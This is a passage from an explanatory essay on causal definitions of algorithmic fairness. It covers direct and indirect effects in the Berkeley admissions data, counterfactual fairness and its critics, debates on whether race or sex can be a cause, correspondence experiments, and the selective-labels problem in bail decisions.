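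The two parts add up to 21 points only because men have the same 5-point advantage in both departments. In general, the total effect equals the direct effect minus the indirect effect of the reverse change, from 1 to 0 (Berarducci, Rossetto and colleagues, 2026, *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting*). In the Berkeley table, admitting the women at the men's rates in each department would leave the women's overall rate at 30%, so the natural direct effect is zero. Giving them the men's choice of departments would raise it to 51%, an indirect effect of 21 points, although the whole gap is only 14. Admitting the men at the women's rates would raise the men's overall rate by 7 points. So the same table shows either no direct effect or a 7-point advantage for women, depending on whose choices we hold fixed. The results differ because the women's advantage was concentrated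 in department A, where many men but few women applied.

All of these figures also assume that no hidden variable affects both the choice of department and admission. If only unusually well-prepared women applied to department A, an unbiased department would have admitted them at a higher rate than the men, so equal rates would have concealed a bias against them.

### Choosing the objectionable paths

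With more variables, the protected attribute can have effects along more causal paths. Under path-specific fairness, someone must decide which of these paths are objectionable, and the attribute's effect along them must be zero. *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs* (2024) defines a fair predictor this way and credits the approach to Nabi and Shpitser (2018) and Chiappa (2019).

Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, give an example from college admissions. Race affects educational opportunities, which affect both how well prepared an applicant is and, separately, the applicant's test score, for instance through access to coaching. Preparation affects the score too. A committee might accept the influence of race that runs through preparation but object to the path

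race → opportunities → test score → decision.

An example with invented numbers shows how to isolate this path. Suppose opportunities equal 10 in one group and 6 in the other, an applicant's preparation equals opportunities + 5, and the test score equals preparation + 2 × opportunities. An applicant from the second group has preparation 11 and a score of 23. Changing race along the objectionable path only means using 10 for opportunities in the score equation while keeping preparation at 11, which gives a score of 31. Changing race along both paths would give preparation 15 and a score of 35. Of the 12-point difference, 8 points come from the path the committee objects to and 4 come from preparation. The committee's rule is fair in this sense if, among applicants with the same record, it would admit the same proportion using the altered scores as it does using the actual ones.

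Another committee could make a different choice about which influences of race are unfair. Nilforoshan and colleagues mention one that wants to consider race directly, as part of an affirmative-action policy, and to block only its influence through biased tests. At Berkeley, one person might regard the choice of department as the applicant's own decision, while another might point to the social pressure that keeps women out of some subjects. They could disagree about whether the admissions were fair even if they agreed on every number in the table.

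American law makes a similar distinction between disparate treatment and disparate impact. *Causal Fairness Analysis* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2022) relates the direct effect to disparate treatment, which means using the protected attribute itself in a decision. Disparate impact concerns neutral-looking practices that harm a protected group. An employer can defend such a practice as a business necessity, which in causal terms means arguing that a particular indirect path is legitimate.

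### The standard fairness model

Drawing every arrow between dozens of variables is hard. Plečko and Bareinboim reduce the work with the standard fairness model, which needs only four groups:

- X, the protected attribute
- Z, variables that may be correlated with X but that X does not affect
- W, mediators, which X may affect
- Y, the outcome.

An analyst does not have to specify how the variables within Z, or those within W, affect each other. For COMPAS, software that predicts reoffending for courts in Broward County, Florida, Plečko and Bareinboim put age and gender in Z, and juvenile offences, prior offences and the degree of the charge in W. The outcome is whether the software labelled a defendant high-risk, which it did 9 percentage points more often for non-white defendants than for white ones.

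The model splits such a gap into direct, indirect and spurious parts, with the spurious part coming from Z. Suppose Z is age, and a tool flags 40% of young defendants and 20% of older ones, whatever their race. If 50% of defendants in one racial group are young, compared with 30% in the other, the tool flags 30% of the first group and 26% of the second. This 4-point gap is entirely spurious, because race affects neither age nor, at a given age, the tool's output.

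If no hidden variable confounds the groups, the data determine all three parts:

total effect = Σ_z [P(y | x₁, z) − P(y | x₀, z)] P(z)
direct effect = Σ_z,w [P(y | x₁, z, w) − P(y | x₀, z, w)] P(w | x₀, z) P(z)
indirect effect = Σ_z,w P(y | x₀, z, w) [P(w | x₁, z) − P(w | x₀, z)] P(z)
spurious effect = observed gap − total effect.

The first line is the back-door formula, applied once for each value of X. The second changes X while keeping the mediators as they would be under x₀, and the third changes the mediators while keeping X fixed.

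The formulas give an answer for any grouping of the variables, so the conclusion depends on the grouping chosen. Berarducci and colleagues apply them twice to American census data to explain why women more often have low incomes. They first put education in Z and working hours in W. The gap is about 19 points and the direct effect about 16, which looks like substantial discrimination. They then replace education with native country and "relationship", a person's role in the household, and add occupation to W. With this grouping, the gap is 17 points, the total effect is half a point, and nearly all the rest is a spurious effect of relationship.

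Both groupings are doubtful. Sex can affect education, so education belongs among the mediators. The values of "relationship" include husband and wife, so for many married people the variable records their sex. Putting it in Z almost guarantees that sex itself will seem to have little effect, and the output includes no warning about this.

### Counterfactual fairness

The effects so far are averages, and an average can be zero because a rule favours half the members of a group and harms the other half. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, therefore define fairness for individuals. Let A be the protected attribute, X the other recorded features and U the background variables, which nothing in the model causes. A predictor Ŷ is counterfactually fair if, for every x, a, a′ and y,

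P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a).

The conditions after the bar are the same on both sides and describe the person as they are. The left subscript keeps the person's group unchanged, while the right subscript changes it to a′, including any effects of that change on other variables. The definition assumes that changing someone's race or sex has a clear meaning, which some researchers dispute.

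Leaving the protected attribute A out of a predictor does not ensure counterfactual fairness. In an example from Kusner and colleagues, aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one race also prefer red cars but drive no more aggressively, so an insurer that looks only at the colour of the car overcharges them. In a linear version, the preference for red is X = A + U, where A is race and U is aggression, and accidents depend only on U. Regressing accidents on both X and A recovers U = X − A, so the fair predictor needs race as an input to cancel its influence on X.

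Their main example uses a survey of 21,790 students at 163 American law schools. The task is to predict first-year grades from race, sex, earlier grades and the score on the LSAT, the entrance exam. In one of their models, race and sex shift the LSAT score by fixed amounts, and an error term ε stands for everything else about the student. Suppose, with invented figures and leaving sex aside, that the average score is 36 in one racial group and 32 in the other, and that an applicant from the second group scores 35. The counterfactual takes three steps:

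1. Abduction: infer the background variables from the record. Here ε = 35 − 32 = 3.
2. Action: replace the equation for race with the other value.
3. Prediction: compute the rest of the model with the same ε. The score would have been 36 + 3 = 39.

A predictor that uses the raw score is unfair because it would give this applicant a better prediction in the counterfactual world. A predictor that uses only ε would give the same prediction in both worlds.

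Kusner and colleagues describe three levels of assumption. At the first level, the predictor uses only recorded features that the protected attribute does not affect. The law-school data contain no such features. At the second, the modeller assumes a hidden variable, here the student's "knowledge", and abduction gives a probability distribution for it instead of a single value. The model with ε belongs to the third level, which assumes the most and extracts the most information.

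| Predictor | Typical error in first-year grade (RMSE) |
|---|---|
| All features | 0.873 |
| All except race and sex | 0.894 |
| Knowledge only (level 2) | 0.929 |
| Error terms only (level 3) | 0.918 |

The fair predictors have errors 5% to 6% higher than the predictor that uses all the variables. This increase is modest, and it is not purely a loss, because Kusner and colleagues believe that race and sex also bias the first-year grades being predicted.

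Kusner and colleagues tested the two ordinary predictors by swapping students' race or sex in the fitted knowledge model. The predictor that used all features gave different predictions when race changed, but nearly the same ones when sex changed. This result depends on the accuracy of the knowledge model, and they acknowledge that the equations behind a counterfactual are in general unfalsifiable, even with experimental data on every variable. *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (2024) applies a different kind of counterfactual to the same data, without intervening on race, and finds that it can have different implications for which model to use.

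The basic definition concerns the total effect of A, so opposite effects can cancel. Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, discusses an example by Plečko and Bareinboim in which one gender performs one unit lower on average but receives one unit more pay for the same performance. Average pay is equal, so the total effect is zero despite the direct discrimination. Silva, who co-wrote the 2017 paper, replies that its definition was meant for building new predictors, not for auditing existing salaries, and that path-specific versions can separate the two effects. An auditor who uses the definition anyway should also calculate the direct effect.

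### Is it the same as equal acceptance rates?

Demographic parity requires a predictor's output to have the same distribution in every group, which for a yes-or-no decision means equal acceptance rates. It needs no causal model, and critics consider it crude. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) argue in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* that counterfactual fairness, a more elaborate definition, is basically equivalent to demographic parity.

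One half of their argument holds if the background variables are independent of the protected attribute and the predictor uses nothing else, because its output is then independent of the attribute too. In the law-school example, ε has the same distribution in each racial group by assumption, so predictions based on it do too. Silva accepts this but notes that it fails for predictors that use other variables correlated with the attribute, such as age in the COMPAS example, and for path-specific versions.

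In the other half of their argument, Rosenblatt and Witter claim that a trivial modification can make any predictor with demographic parity counterfactually fair. They label the predictor's output as the latent variable u and define a new predictor that returns u. Changing a person's group in this model does not change u, so the prediction stays the same.

Silva objects that a number does not become a background variable just because it is called one. The counterexample uses only a score X, which has mean 0 and variance 1 in both groups and also serves as the prediction. Demographic parity holds. For someone in the first group with a score of 2, the score they would have had in the second group depends on the correlation ρ between a person's two potential scores. If ρ = 1, it is also 2, and the predictor is counterfactually fair. If ρ = 0.5, because group membership helps some people and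 hurts others, the counterfactual score averages 1 and has an 88% chance of being below 2. Nobody ever has both scores, so ρ cannot be estimated from any data, even experimental data.

Rosenblatt and Witter acknowledge that parity does not guarantee counterfactual fairness under a causal model fixed in advance. In their theorem, the analyst may choose the model after seeing the predictor. Silva's argument is more convincing, since a definition that lets analysts choose a causal model that makes their predictor fair would never exclude a predictor that satisfies parity.

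In practice, the two sides use similar methods. In the additive model for law schools, the "fair" part of a score is the score minus the group's average, which can be calculated without any reference to causes. One of Rosenblatt and Witter's simple methods does almost the same. It standardises predictions within each group and puts them back on a common scale, which also preserves the order of people within a group. They report that two such methods beat three existing algorithms for counterfactual fairness on accuracy, speed and fairness. Silva disputes part of the comparison because Rosenblatt and Witter's version of the first level only leaves out the protected attributes, which is the approach the red-car example was meant to discredit.

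### Policies that are worse for every stated goal

Nilforoshan and colleagues study college admissions under these definitions. They consider people who all want more graduates but disagree about how much, if at all, they value admitting more students from an under-represented group. A policy is strongly Pareto dominated if all of these people prefer some other policy that offers no more places.

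Suppose two groups of 100 applicants compete for 100 places. In the first group, 60 are strong candidates, with a 90% chance of graduating, and 40 are weak ones, with a 50% chance. In the second group, 40 are strong and 60 are weak. A lottery admits about 50 from each group and produces about 70 graduates. Another policy admits 49 strong candidates from the first group, and all 40 strong candidates and 11 weak ones from the second. It produces about 86 graduates and admits one more person from the second group, so nobody in this set of people has a reason to prefer the lottery.

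Counterfactual fairness can force a college to hold a lottery that gives every applicant the same chance of admission. Some applicants have the highest chance, p. The definition requires p to equal the average chance over all the scores they might have had in the other group. No chance is higher than p, so every one of those scores must also carry the chance p. If they might have had any score at all, everyone in the other group has the chance p. The same argument in reverse shows that everyone in their own group does too.

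The proof requires that the rule treat people fairly given their full record, that any score could turn into any other when race changes, and that the record contain nothing that race leaves unaffected. If the record also contained age, for example, the college could admit people by age alone. The second condition fails if race shifts everyone's score by the same amount c, and admission thresholds that differ by c are then fair. Nilforoshan and colleagues expect such uniform shifts to be rare, but the additive law-school model assumes one. In Silva's example, what the definition permits depends on ρ, which cannot be determined from any data. It permits a threshold if ρ = 1, but if ρ is between 0 and 1, the only rule based on group and score that it permits is the lottery.

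A more general theorem covers path-specific fairness and definitions based on what would happen if the college admitted someone. For almost every distribution of applicants, any policy satisfying one of these definitions is strongly Pareto dominated. The theorem assumes that the people judging the policy agree on how applicants rank within each group and on which applicants are worth admitting at all. It also assumes that the value of admitting an applicant varies continuously, without large clusters of ties. Counterfactual equalized odds, for example, requires equal admission rates across groups among applicants who would graduate if admitted, and also among those who would not. The best policies for the people described above admit everyone over some threshold in each group. If admission rates are equal among applicants who would graduate, each group's threshold determines the other's,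 and the number of places then fixes both. The rates among applicants who would not graduate would then be equal only by coincidence. In a simulation with 100,000 applicants, the best policy under each causal definition produced fewer graduates and less diversity than some alternative.

Silva replies that counterfactual fairness constrains predictions, and that decisions can take other goals into account afterwards. For example, a college could predict grades fairly and then reserve places for a particular group. This answers critics who expected the definition to allocate places well by itself, but Silva was discussing counterfactual fairness in general, not this theorem. The theorem concerns the final decisions, and a college that adjusts them to reach its goals will generally no longer satisfy the definition at that stage.

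The theorem also does not cover people who think it wrong in itself to judge applicants by a score that discrimination has distorted. Such a person might accept a policy that produces fewer graduates. Nilforoshan and colleagues prefer to state the desired outcomes and maximise them directly, which still requires estimating each decision's causal effects.

Silva recognises that a business owner who faces local prejudice may be more likely to default on a loan, and that a counterfactually fair score does not lower that risk. Silva suggests that public funds or tax incentives for banks could help spread the cost of failure beyond the borrower, which is a policy decision that constraints on a predictor cannot settle.

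### Do fairness and robustness conflict?

Robustness requires a model's performance to stay the same when the environment changes, and fairness requires its behaviour to stay the same when the protected attribute changes. In *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is the Solution*, Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues (2026) argue that many trade-offs in machine learning arise because such requirements are incompatible when a model must satisfy them for every correlation. In their view, a causal graph would let the model satisfy each requirement only along the paths where it matters.

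Requirements about different variables can conflict. For example, one requirement might be that average predictions are equal across age groups, and another that the same rule applies at every hospital. A model that makes the same prediction for everyone meets both, but it is useless. Suppose a laboratory score predicts readmission equally well at every hospital. At one hospital, it averages 60 for older patients and 50 for younger ones, so subtracting 10 from older patients' scores makes the averages equal. At a second hospital, the gap is only 4 points, so the same rule puts older patients' average 6 points below that of younger patients. Either the rule must vary by hospital, or the averages will differ in at least one of them. The conflict disappears if people decide that age may legitimately affect predictions through laboratory results, because no adjustment is then needed.

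In their simulation of hospital readmissions, Binkyte and colleagues allow the path from age through laboratory results but forbid the direct effect of age and the path through type of insurance. The hospitals also differ in policies that affect readmission and in recording artefacts that are only correlated with it. A standard fairness penalty, which cannot distinguish the two paths from age, weakened both and reduced accuracy considerably without improving robustness. A model built from the causal graph performed best on fairness, privacy and explainability.

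The way the scores are defined nearly guarantees that ranking. The fairness score measures how little predictions respond to insurance, and the graph-based model discards insurance. The explainability score is the share of variation that comes from features approved under the graph. The robustness result is more informative, because a method using only partial causal knowledge, trained across several hospitals, did better than the model with the full graph. All these results come from one synthetic data set, in what Binkyte and colleagues call a proof of concept. They also concede that some fairness conflicts are disagreements about values, in which people accept that a causal path exists but dispute whether a decision may rely on it.

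## Can race or sex be treated as a cause?

Counterfactual fairness and the effects computed from the Berkeley data both depend on what would have happened if a person's race or sex had been different. Statisticians and philosophers disagree about whether that question has an answer. Many applied researchers simply take a side, as Nastl and Hardt did when they counted sex as a cause of diabetes and mentioned the dispute in a footnote.

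### Holland's rule and Pearl's reply

Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, limits causes to "things that could, in principle, be treatments in experiments". The experiment may be unethical or impossible to carry out, but each individual must be able to receive either treatment, because an effect is the difference between two potential outcomes of the same individual. A pupil's schooling can therefore be a cause of a test result. Holland argues that race and sex cannot, because they are attributes, and an individual whose attributes changed would no longer be the same individual. In his view, saying that a student did well in an exam because she is a woman can mean only that women did better than men on average. Holland and Donald Rubin made up the motto "no causation without manipulation" for this position, as Greiner recalls in *Causation and Manipulation*.

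The rule excludes a great deal. Holland even doubts that a pupil's scholastic achievement can affect the choice of a secondary school, because achievement is hard to imagine as a treatment. Yet an experimenter could easily change the grades printed on an application, and researchers later used the same idea to study race.

In *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, Pearl (2018) rejects the rule. He is responding to the epidemiologists Hernán and Taubman, who argued that obesity has no well-defined effect on mortality because losing the same weight through diet or through exercise can have different consequences. Pearl replies that those consequences are effects of diet and exercise. The expression do(obesity = x) describes a hypothetical minimal change that sets obesity to x and leaves every process that responds to obesity as it was. Similarly, nobody can change the pressure in a tyre without changing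 the temperature, the volume or the amount of air, but pressure still affects how bumpy the ride is. On this account, sex is a cause because other variables, such as hormone levels and height, respond to it.

Pearl's argument is a convincing answer to Holland, since a model can define an effect that no experiment could measure. But the modeller still has to decide which change to imagine. If an applicant's sex had been different from conception, her upbringing, schooling and choice of department might all have differed too. If only the entry on her application form had been different, only the behaviour of the people who read it would have changed. Both effects are well defined in a suitable model, and they can differ greatly in size.

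### The constitutive objection

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, object to something other than the difficulty of the experiment. They argue that a causal graph misrepresents what sex is. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Separating direct from indirect effects in a causal graph requires modularity, the property Haavelmo called autonomy: one mechanism can change while the others hold.
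2. A graph with an arrow from sex to choice of department therefore treats sex as something that would stay the same if the arrow disappeared. Only a bodily trait fits that description.
3. Sex as a social category consists partly of practices and expectations, including ideas about which subjects suit men and which suit women. These are parts of the category, so the relation between them and sex is constitutive, not causal.
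4. Changing them changes what sex is, so there is no reason to expect its other effects to stay the same.
5. Falling back on the bodily trait does not help, because a trait without social meaning cannot explain why discrimination is a distinctive wrong.

They use an analogy with religion for the third and fourth steps. If belief in the Pope's infallibility is part of what makes Catholicism what it is, the belief is neither a cause nor an effect of Catholicism. Asking for the effect of being Catholic with that belief held constant is like asking how water would behave without one of its hydrogen atoms, which would make it a different substance. Their example for the fifth step is an admissions officer who dislikes attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them. Rejecting applicants for their earlobes would be irrational and perhaps unkind, but it would resemble sex discrimination only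 in a society that also steered people with attached earlobes towards some careers and away from others.

In the Berkeley case, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann point out that mathematics is "a male-y thing", and that this is part of what being a man or a woman means in our society. Holding department fixed to find the direct effect of sex therefore removes part of the category whose treatment is in question. In their view, a direct effect of zero would not show that the university acted fairly. They also hold that acting on sex is not always wrongful, so the overall gap would not be enough to prove unfairness. An investigator would first have to describe what makes up sex as a social category, and then argue about which ways of acting on it are unfair. The investigator might ask, for instance, whether the university gave fewer places to certain fields because women chose them.

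The argument is weakest where it separates constituents from effects. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann give no general test for what is constitutive, and say they do not explore how to determine it. They also concede that one Catholic can reject the Pope without changing Catholicism. By the same reasoning, one woman can apply to a physics department without changing what it means to be a woman. The objection is therefore strongest against quantities like the 21-point indirect effect at Berkeley, which requires imagining that all the women chose departments as men did. It is weaker against a question about how one department would have treated one application, although the person reading that application would still associate physics with men.

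*Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) tries to treat race both as a cause and as something made up of other features. It represents race as a high-level variable, and the modeller has to state which lower-level features make it up. Critics can then dispute that list without giving up causal models altogether.

### Choices hidden in a counterfactual

Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, examine the sentence "if Nora had not been Latina, she would not have been denied the loan". Under a standard philosophical account, due to Lewis and Stalnaker, the sentence is true if Nora gets the loan in the possible worlds most similar to ours in which she is not Latina. The answer therefore depends on which worlds count as most similar. In their example, Nora earns $40,000, and the lender would have accepted her at $60,000.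 To extend the example, suppose that discrimination against her parents lowered her income by $20,000. The sentence is false if her income is still $40,000 in the most similar world, because the lender still refuses, and true if her family never faced discrimination in that world, because she then earns $60,000. A causal graph gives an answer only because someone has already decided whether to draw an arrow from ethnicity to income.

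Kasirzadeh and Smart also ask which theory of race could make sense of a counterfactual change of race. Some people regard race as biological, some deny that races exist, and constructivists hold that history and power created racial categories. Kasirzadeh and Smart conclude that counterfactual fairness perhaps fits only the biological view, which they consider scientifically outdated. They therefore ask developers to state what they take race to be, whom they consulted, which of a person's features they hold fixed and why, and whether the answer stays the same if they evaluate the counterfactual differently.

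The checklist is useful, but the conclusion about biology is too strong. Kusner and colleagues suggested intervening on the perception of race. Kasirzadeh and Smart reject this because there is no agreed perception of race to intervene on. But experimenters who change the name on an application need only assume that employers classify people by name, an assumption that someone who denies that races exist can accept. The lack of agreement is a good reason for experimenters to report exactly what they changed.

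### Perceived race and the bundle of sticks

Greiner and Rubin (2011), in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, keep the requirement that a cause be manipulable, but treat the decision-maker's perception of a trait as the cause, rather than the trait itself. They ask how a decision would have differed if the decision-maker had perceived the person as belonging to another race. Greiner explains in *Timing Is Everything* that a natural starting point for the treatment is the moment when the decision-maker first perceives the trait.

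That date determines which variables an analyst may adjust for. If race acts from birth, a defendant's schooling and criminal record are possible mediators. If the treatment begins when a prosecutor opens the file, the record comes earlier, so the analyst can legitimately adjust for it. A plea offer the prosecutor makes a week later could still be a consequence of the treatment. This later start excludes from the effect any discrimination by the police who created the record.

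Sen and Wasow (2016), in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, instead divide race into elements, some of which can change. They recommend two designs. One measures how people respond to a racial cue, such as a name or a photograph. The other uses variation within a racial group, for example by comparing lighter-skinned and darker-skinned Black defendants. Pepinsky (2014), in *When Your Epistemology Won’t Cooperate with Reality*, endorses dividing race this way but suspects that such studies manipulate the conditions under which people encounter race, rather than race or its elements.

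The elements may also fail to add up. Suppose that an employer calls back applicants at these invented rates:

| | Suburban address | City address |
|---|---|---|
| White-sounding name | 10% | 9% |
| Black-sounding name | 8% | 5% |

Starting from the top left, changing only the name lowers the score by 2 points, changing only the address lowers it by 1, and changing both lowers it by 5. Each comparison gives a sound causal estimate. The remaining 2 points arise only when both change, so there is no single correct way to divide the 5 points between name and address.

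### Correspondence experiments

In a correspondence experiment, researchers send employers fictitious applications and assign the names at random. As in the draft lottery, random assignment rules out confounding, so the gap in callbacks estimates the effect of the name.

For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan sent 4,870 résumés in response to newspaper job ads in Boston and Chicago. Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with white-sounding names and 6.45% of those with Black-sounding names. The 3.2-point gap has a standard error of about 0.8 points if responses are independent, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. A stronger résumé also raised callbacks more for applicants with white-sounding names than for those with Black-sounding names.

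Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, sent more than 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest American companies. Distinctively Black names lowered the chance of a contact by 2.1 percentage points, from a base of about 25%. The relative gap is much smaller than in the earlier study, but the two studies covered different employers, jobs and periods, so the comparison does not show that discrimination has declined.

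The larger study also had enough data to compare companies. The fifth of companies with the largest racial gaps accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. The researchers identified 23 companies as discriminating against Black applicants, using a method designed to keep the expected share of false accusations to 5%. If an auditor sent one company 500 applications with each type of name, and contact rates were near 25%, the measured gap would have a standard error of about 2.7 points. That is more than the average gap, so the auditor probably couldn't tell a typical company's gap from zero. Testing a language model that screens applicants is much easier, because an auditor can swap the names and rerun it as often as needed.

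### Does a name signal race alone?

Using a name as an instrument for perceived race requires that it affect callbacks only through what the employer believes about race. If 80% of employers read the names as intended and the others ignored them, a callback gap of 3.2 percentage points would mean an effect of 3.2/0.8 = 4 points among those who noticed. This calculation fails if employers also infer something else from the names.

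Names that signal race often signal other things too. *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2024) cites studies in which names associated with Black people also triggered beliefs about social class and criminal records. Bertrand and Mullainathan looked for signs that employers were inferring social class from the names in their résumé experiment and found little. Such an inference may not be a flaw in the experiment, however. If an employer assumes that Lakisha is poor because the name suggests that she is Black, that assumption may be part of perceiving race.

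Researchers often try to block such inferences by supplying the missing information. *Audit Experiments of Racial Discrimination and the Importance of Symmetry* discusses an experiment in which emails to state legislators stated the sender's party, so that the legislators would not have to guess it from race. The order of the cues matters, because a legislator who sees the name in the address line and deletes the email never reads about the party.

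Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that researchers who hold "everything else" constant have already decided which similarities entitle people to equal treatment. If a prosecutor is told that a Black man and a white man were both arrested in a poor, mostly Black neighbourhood, the two cases look alike on paper, but only the white man's presence there is unexpected. Perceived race can also change the meaning of other facts. In research they cite, people were more likely to see a push as violent when the person pushing was Black.

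*Signal Manipulation and the Causal Status of Race* argues that neither perceived race, nor the "bundle of sticks" view of race, nor the rejection of causal models explains how such experiments test for discrimination. It focuses on signals of race. Whether researchers can manipulate these signals depends less on what race is than the critics assume.

### Disadvantage before the decision

A correspondence experiment gives both applicants the same résumé, which removes any earlier disadvantage from the comparison. Suppose an employer calls back 30% of applicants with a degree and 10% of those without one, whatever their names. If 40% of white applicants and 20% of Black applicants have degrees, the employer calls back 18% of white applicants and 14% of Black applicants, but the experiment would find no gap. It also does not measure discrimination in interviews, pay and promotion, or in jobs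 that people find through friends.

Many researchers accept this limit and say that they measure discrimination only at the stage they study. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann doubt that the stages can be separated so neatly. They discuss a 2022 study by Gaebler and colleagues, which found that prosecutors charged Black and white arrestees with similar files at similar rates and concluded that perceived race had limited effects on those decisions. But suppose that police make an arrest for 40% of offences in Black neighbourhoods and 20% in white ones. Two prior arrests then correspond to about five offences for a Black arrestee and ten for a white one. A prosecutor who treats their files alike is treating different conduct alike, while one who corrects for the difference in policing will charge white arrestees more often than Black arrestees with similar files. Charging rates alone cannot determine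 which prosecutor discriminates, because the answer depends on what counts as fair treatment.

### What an auditor can claim

Suppose a company's records show callbacks for 12% of white applicants and 8% of Black applicants, and a large correspondence experiment at the same company finds rates of 10% and 9%.

Under Holland's rule, the auditor can say that changing the name causes an applicant to lose 1 point, but the 4-point gap in the records is only an association. Under Pearl's approach, the auditor can also estimate how much of the 4-point gap is an effect of race, and by which paths, but must draw and defend a causal graph to do so. Under Greiner and Rubin's approach, the auditor can say that perceived race at the screening stage causes the 1-point loss, if the names signal nothing that the auditor wants to exclude. An auditor who follows Sen and Wasow would specify which element of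 race was tested, and would need further experiments before making claims about addresses or accents.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann would want the auditor to say what race consists of, and how the company ought to treat applicants in light of it, before calling either figure the amount of discrimination. Kasirzadeh and Smart would ask the auditor to put those choices in writing. But none of these positions gives the company grounds to deny that it called back fewer people when the same résumé carried a Black-sounding name. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that a researcher can study the effect of a cue such as a name, as long as nobody mistakes that effect for the effect of perceiving race.

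## Judging algorithms when outcomes are seen only for some people

A court learns whether a defendant misses a hearing or commits a new crime only if a judge releases them, and a bank learns whether an applicant repays only if it makes the loan. Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) point out in *The Selective Labels Problem* that it is therefore hard to tell whether an algorithm would decide better than people do, since people's decisions determine which outcomes anyone can see.

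### Learning from released defendants

Suppose two racial groups, A and B, each have 1,000 defendants, and all the defendants have identical records apart from race. In each group, 500 people have a steady home and a 20% risk of misconduct if released, and 500 have no steady home and a 60% risk. The judge asks about housing at the hearing, but nobody records the answer in the data. The judge releases everyone with a steady home. Of those without one, the judge releases half in group A and none in group B.

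| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Released, steady home | 500 | 500 |
| Released, no steady home | 250 | 0 |
| Misconduct among the released | 250 of 750 (33%) | 100 of 500 (20%) |
| Misconduct if the judge released everyone | 400 of 1,000 (40%) | 400 of 1,000 (40%) |

A model trained on the released defendants predicts a risk of 33% for group A and 20% for group B. These predictions are too low by 7 points for group A and by 20 points for group B, but an auditor who compares them with the recorded outcomes will find them accurate for both groups. The predictions differ between the groups only because the judge treated group B more harshly, so a court that followed the model would favour group B.

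More data of the same kind would not help. Chen, Li and Mao (2023), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, note that as the sample grows, a classifier's error rate on the labelled cases approaches

P(Y ≠ f(X) | D = 1),

where D = 1 means that the judge released the defendant. The court needs P(Y ≠ f(X)), the error rate among all defendants.

*Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) describes a medical version, in which a model predicts acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart, from electrocardiogram traces. Doctors order further tests for some patients because of symptoms or history that the trace does not show. If the doctors choose well, tested patients with unremarkable traces are unusually likely to be ill. A model can then learn to treat an unremarkable trace as a sign of danger, which is wrong for untested patients.

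### Contraction

Many courts assign cases to judges almost at random, and some judges release more people than others. A lenient judge's records therefore contain outcomes for the kind of people a stricter judge would jail. In econometric terms, the judge is an instrument for release.

Lakkaraju and colleagues use this fact in a method they call contraction. Suppose that two judges each hear 1,000 randomly assigned cases. The lenient one releases 900 people, of whom 270 commit misconduct, and the strict one releases 700, of whom 175 do. To compare an algorithm with the strict judge:

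1. Take the 900 people whom the lenient judge released, and let the algorithm score their risk from their records.
2. Remove the 200 with the highest scores, as if the algorithm had jailed them. This leaves 700, the number that the strict judge released.
3. Count the misconduct among these 700, which the court has on record. If 130 of the 200 people removed had committed misconduct, 140 cases remain.
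4. Compare this figure with the strict judge's 175. The algorithm reduces misconduct by 20% and jails no more people.

The comparison is fair even if the strict judge uses information missing from the data. Random assignment makes the two pools of defendants alike in unrecorded ways too, and the strict judge's 175 is a count of real outcomes, so it includes any benefit from that information.

However, the 100 people whom the lenient judge jailed stay in jail throughout the calculation, so contraction tests the algorithm combined with that judge. If the algorithm alone would have released some of those 100, nobody knows how they would have behaved. The method also cannot evaluate any policy that releases more than 90% of defendants. It can be imprecise, because it depends on the most lenient judge's cases. With 1,000 cases per judge, the difference of 35 has a standard error of about 16.

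### Bail decisions in New York

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, applied this reasoning to bail in New York City. They trained a model on released defendants' records to predict who would fail to appear in court, the only risk judges are supposed to consider under New York law. They then simulated a policy that jails the people with the highest predicted risk. The policy could reduce failures to appear, which they call "crime", by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in failures to appear.

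Judges may have aims that such a model ignores, like preventing violence or avoiding racial inequity. But in the simulations, every category of crime fell, including violent crime, and the policy could achieve this while reducing racial disparities.

The percentages come from a simulated policy that contraction cannot evaluate, because the policy ranks all defendants afresh and releases some people whom the judges jailed. Kleinberg and colleagues estimated those people's outcomes from released defendants with similar records. If the jailed defendants were riskier than the released defendants with similar records, the true gains would be smaller. Contraction is safer evidence that the model ranks defendants better than the stricter judges do, because it uses only observed outcomes.

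The judges' decisions might be defensible if they have private information or weigh the risks differently. The economist Ashesh Rambachan allowed for both possibilities in an analysis of 758,027 New York decisions. Courthouse News, in *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*, reports that the decisions of at least 32% of judges were inconsistent with expected utility maximisation. Preferences and private information cannot fully explain these judges' decisions, which must include systematic errors in predicting risk.

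A better prediction helps only if judges use it. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) found that 90% of the judges studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it.

### How much of the racial gap is discrimination?

*Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2022) covers 595,186 New York cases from 2008 to 2013, heard by 268 judges. The judges released 76.7% of white defendants and 69.5% of Black defendants. This 7.2-point gap falls to 6.8 points when comparing defendants who appeared in the same court at about the same time.

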